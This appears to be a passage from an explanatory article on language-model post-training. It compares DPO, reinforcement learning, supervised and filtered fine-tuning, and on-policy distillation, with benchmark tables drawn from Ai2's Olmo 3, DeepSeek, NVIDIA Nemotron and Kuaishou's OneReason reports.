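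RL can also undo gains from DPO. The longer RL run returned the Think model's AlpacaEval score to exactly its pre-DPO level, and the Instruct model lost about a third of its gain. Scores on this test vary by only about 1.2 points between runs. RL doesn't always lower the score, since the 7-billion-parameter Think model's rose slightly, from 50.6 to 52.1.

Ai2 had tried to prevent such losses by making about a fifth of the RL prompts for Think general chat, with another language model grading the answers. When Ettinger and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on precise instructions alone, its instruction following improved but its AlpacaEval score fell. With the full mixture of tasks, it followed instructions about as well and kept its AlpacaEval score. So the RL stage also trains style, and without the chat prompts the losses would probably have been worse.

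In an outside test of the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model's factual accuracy, *Stick to What You Know* (2026) found that the model made more supported claims after DPO than after SFT, but also refused more often. RL then raised the share of its claims that were supported. But the paper's own model, trained from the same base using only SFT on answers rewritten to fit what the model already knew, had a higher share than any of the Ai2 checkpoints. For factual accuracy, better SFT data could replace both DPO and RL.

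NVIDIA uses reinforcement learning for preferences as well as verifiable tasks in its 120-billion-parameter model, for which *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) lists SFT, RL with verifiers and RLHF among the training stages. The smaller Lightning model was trained with only SFT and RL with verifiers. DPO remains a natural choice where people can hear or see a difference that no program can check. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a speech model trained with DPO on human preferences between recordings in several languages.

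### Why put a cheap stage before RL?

Ettinger and colleagues tested the order directly on the 7-billion-parameter Think model, with 1,000 steps of RL and the same ten benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then RL | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then RL | 74.1 |

DPO alone scored slightly higher than this much RL alone, and the two together scored highest. Ettinger and colleagues write that RL improves the model more after DPO than directly after SFT, but in this table RL added 1.4 points after DPO and 1.8 after SFT. Starting with DPO still helped because RL began from a higher score and kept most of the lead. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a point or less are uncertain.

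A second reason is that GRPO needs a starting model that solves each problem at least occasionally. After DPO, the model was more likely to solve an AIME problem at least once in up to 32 attempts, which gives RL more correct solutions to reinforce.

DPO also takes less compute than RL. A DPO run for Ai2's 32-billion-parameter Think model took at most 18 hours on 64 GPUs, or about 1,150 GPU-hours. Extending the RL run took 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. These figures exclude the compute used to generate the DPO pairs, but a developer can generate those once and reuse them in every run. RL requires new answers throughout training, each up to 32,000 tokens long, and Ai2 used about five times as much compute to generate them as to update the model. If DPO gives a similar gain with a hundredth of the compute, it makes sense to run it first even when RL will follow.

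### Fine-tuning on what RL has found

Filtered fine-tuning can also follow an RL run, to transfer behavior learned through RL to a new model. DeepSeek did this for R1 in 2025. It first trained a model with GRPO, then sampled from it and kept about 600,000 correct and readable solutions. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, ran SFT on the original base model using the combined set, and then ran a second RL stage.

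As in ReST-EM, restarting from the original model keeps any other weight changes from RL out of the new model. DeepSeek also filtered out solutions that mixed languages, which RL had made more common.

*Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar loop. The developers ran RL on a preliminary model, then added the successful solutions to the SFT data for the next one. Whether SFT comes before or after RL in such a pipeline depends partly on which stage is counted as the first.

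Developers can also use SFT to stabilize RL partway through training. The one-billion-parameter model in *Limite 1B* (2026) had one pass of DPO, with rewards averaged over answer length, before RL. The developers used a high learning rate and reused old samples heavily in RL, and training eventually became unstable. A lower learning rate would have made each compute-intensive batch of samples less useful, so they inserted short SFT stages between RL runs and averaged the weights from before and after each stage. They report that averaging kept a balance between the abilities gained in SFT and the sampling behavior learned in RL. The passages on this choice include no comparison with a run that simply used a lower learning rate, so the method is better read as a practical fix than as a tested rule.

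### Merging several specialists

Training one model on many tasks at once can make the tasks compete. A developer can instead use RL to train a specialist for each task and then combine the specialists, for example by filtered fine-tuning.

The Chinese video platform Kuaishou used it for a model that recommends short videos, products, advertisements and live streams. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) gives the steps:

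1. Train four specialists with GRPO, one for each kind of recommendation.
2. Train a single model with GRPO on all four kinds together until it stops improving.
3. Sample reasoning and recommendations from the specialists. Keep those that name an item the user really chose, and remove poor or inconsistent reasoning.
4. Run SFT on the model from step 2 with all the kept samples.

The table shows *recall at 64*, the percentage of the user's actual choices that appear among 64 recommendations. The model reasons before it recommends. The percentages are low because the model has to pick from an enormous catalogue.

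| Training | Video | Products | Advertisements | Live streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.06 | 1.65 | 3.41 | 14.32 |
| RL on all four together | 0.14 | 3.79 | 5.86 | 16.03 |
| Four separate specialists | 0.15 | 3.87 | 7.39 | 18.62 |
| Filtered fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 0.24 | 4.19 | 7.50 | 18.35 |
| On-policy distillation from the specialists | 0.18 | 4.11 | 7.19 | 18.89 |

Filtered fine-tuning produced one model that roughly matched or beat all four specialists. When the model could make only one recommendation, however, it was hardly better than the jointly trained model, and without reasoning it was often worse. The Kuaishou team's explanation is that GRPO concentrates probability on a few safe items, while the pooled successes cover a wider range. Xiong and colleagues saw the opposite effect, a narrowing, when a model trained repeatedly on its own best answers. The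 Kuaishou team instead fine-tuned in a single stage on answers from four other models.

The last row shows the main rival to filtered fine-tuning for this job. In *on-policy distillation*, the student model writes the text and the relevant specialist judges each token. In the OneReason version, if $p_t$ is the probability that the student gave to the token it has just written and $q_t$ is the specialist's probability for the same token, the token's advantage is

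$$\hat A_t = \log \frac{q_t}{p_t}.$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the specialist would have given it 0.4, the advantage is $\ln 4$, about 1.39, and training makes the token more likely. Unlike SFT, which teaches the student to imitate the specialist's text, this method corrects text the student wrote itself. It needs fresh samples and a policy gradient, so it still counts as reinforcement learning under the narrow definition used so far, but it replaces a single score for the whole answer with a signal for every token.

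Large developers have recently moved towards distillation. DeepSeek used filtered solutions for R1, but for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) it trained separate experts in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, each with SFT and then GRPO, and merged them by on-policy distillation. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) presents RL on all tasks at once as an improvement over separate stages, but within months *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) added specialised teachers and distillation, and Nemotron 3.5 Super keeps them.

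In the OneReason comparison, filtered fine-tuning did better on video and advertisements, at least with longer lists of recommendations, while distillation did better on products and live streams. The Kuaishou team argues that filtering has an advantage when success is very rare, because it keeps only reasoning that led to a correct recommendation, whereas distillation also trains on the student's many failed attempts. Mathematics and coding models succeed far more often, which may be one reason DeepSeek and NVIDIA prefer distillation.

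### Does any leading model do without RL?

Llama 3, from 2024, is probably the strongest model whose developer is known to have skipped the policy-gradient step. The DeepSeek and NVIDIA models of 2026 were all trained with RL. Arcee also followed SFT with a short RL run for Trinity Large, even though pretraining took up most of the time on its computing cluster and left room for only light post-training (*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026). None of these models' reports lists a stage that uses reward tokens as Quark does.

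Some smaller reasoning models have been trained without reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues name SmolLM3, which had SFT and a DPO stage, and OpenThinker3, which had only SFT. They also compared the 7-billion-parameter OpenThinker3 with their own model of the same size.

| Test | OpenThinker3, SFT only | Olmo 3 Think after SFT | Olmo 3 Think after all stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 94.5 | 94.4 | 95.1 |
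| AIME 2025 | 57.2 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.0 | 67.8 | 75.2 |
| IFBench | 23.0 | 30.0 | 41.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.0 | 43.9 | 52.1 |

The two SFT models score almost the same on mathematics and programming, and Olmo 3's later stages added about seven points on the harder tests. OpenThinker3's much lower AlpacaEval score can't be due to the lack of RL alone, because Olmo 3 was already far ahead after SFT. The choice of SFT data probably explains most of the gap.

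It is also debatable whether such models avoid RL entirely. OpenThinker3 learned from solutions by QwQ-32B, which the Qwen team had trained with RL. DeepSeek likewise made smaller versions of R1 with SFT on the 800,000 examples it had collected for the main model. Developers can skip RL for the smaller model only because another model has already been trained with it.

More supervised fine-tuning (SFT) doesn't seem to fully replace RL either. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA started with a model that had been through about three passes of SFT. It trained one copy with RL and continued SFT on another until that copy stopped improving, at about five passes. The RL copy matched or beat the SFT copy in every area tested, even after fairly short training.

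OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish full training recipes for their most capable models, so outsiders can't tell whether these companies use DPO or filtered fine-tuning, or in what order. The history of text-davinci-002 is a good reason not to guess from a company's papers. Open projects leave gaps too. When *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) tried to repeat the training of OLMo 2, the logged settings of Ai2's RL runs were not public. The run names gave learning rates of $7 \times 10^{-7}$ and $9 \times 10^{-7}$, while the published commands gave $5 \times 10^{-7}$.
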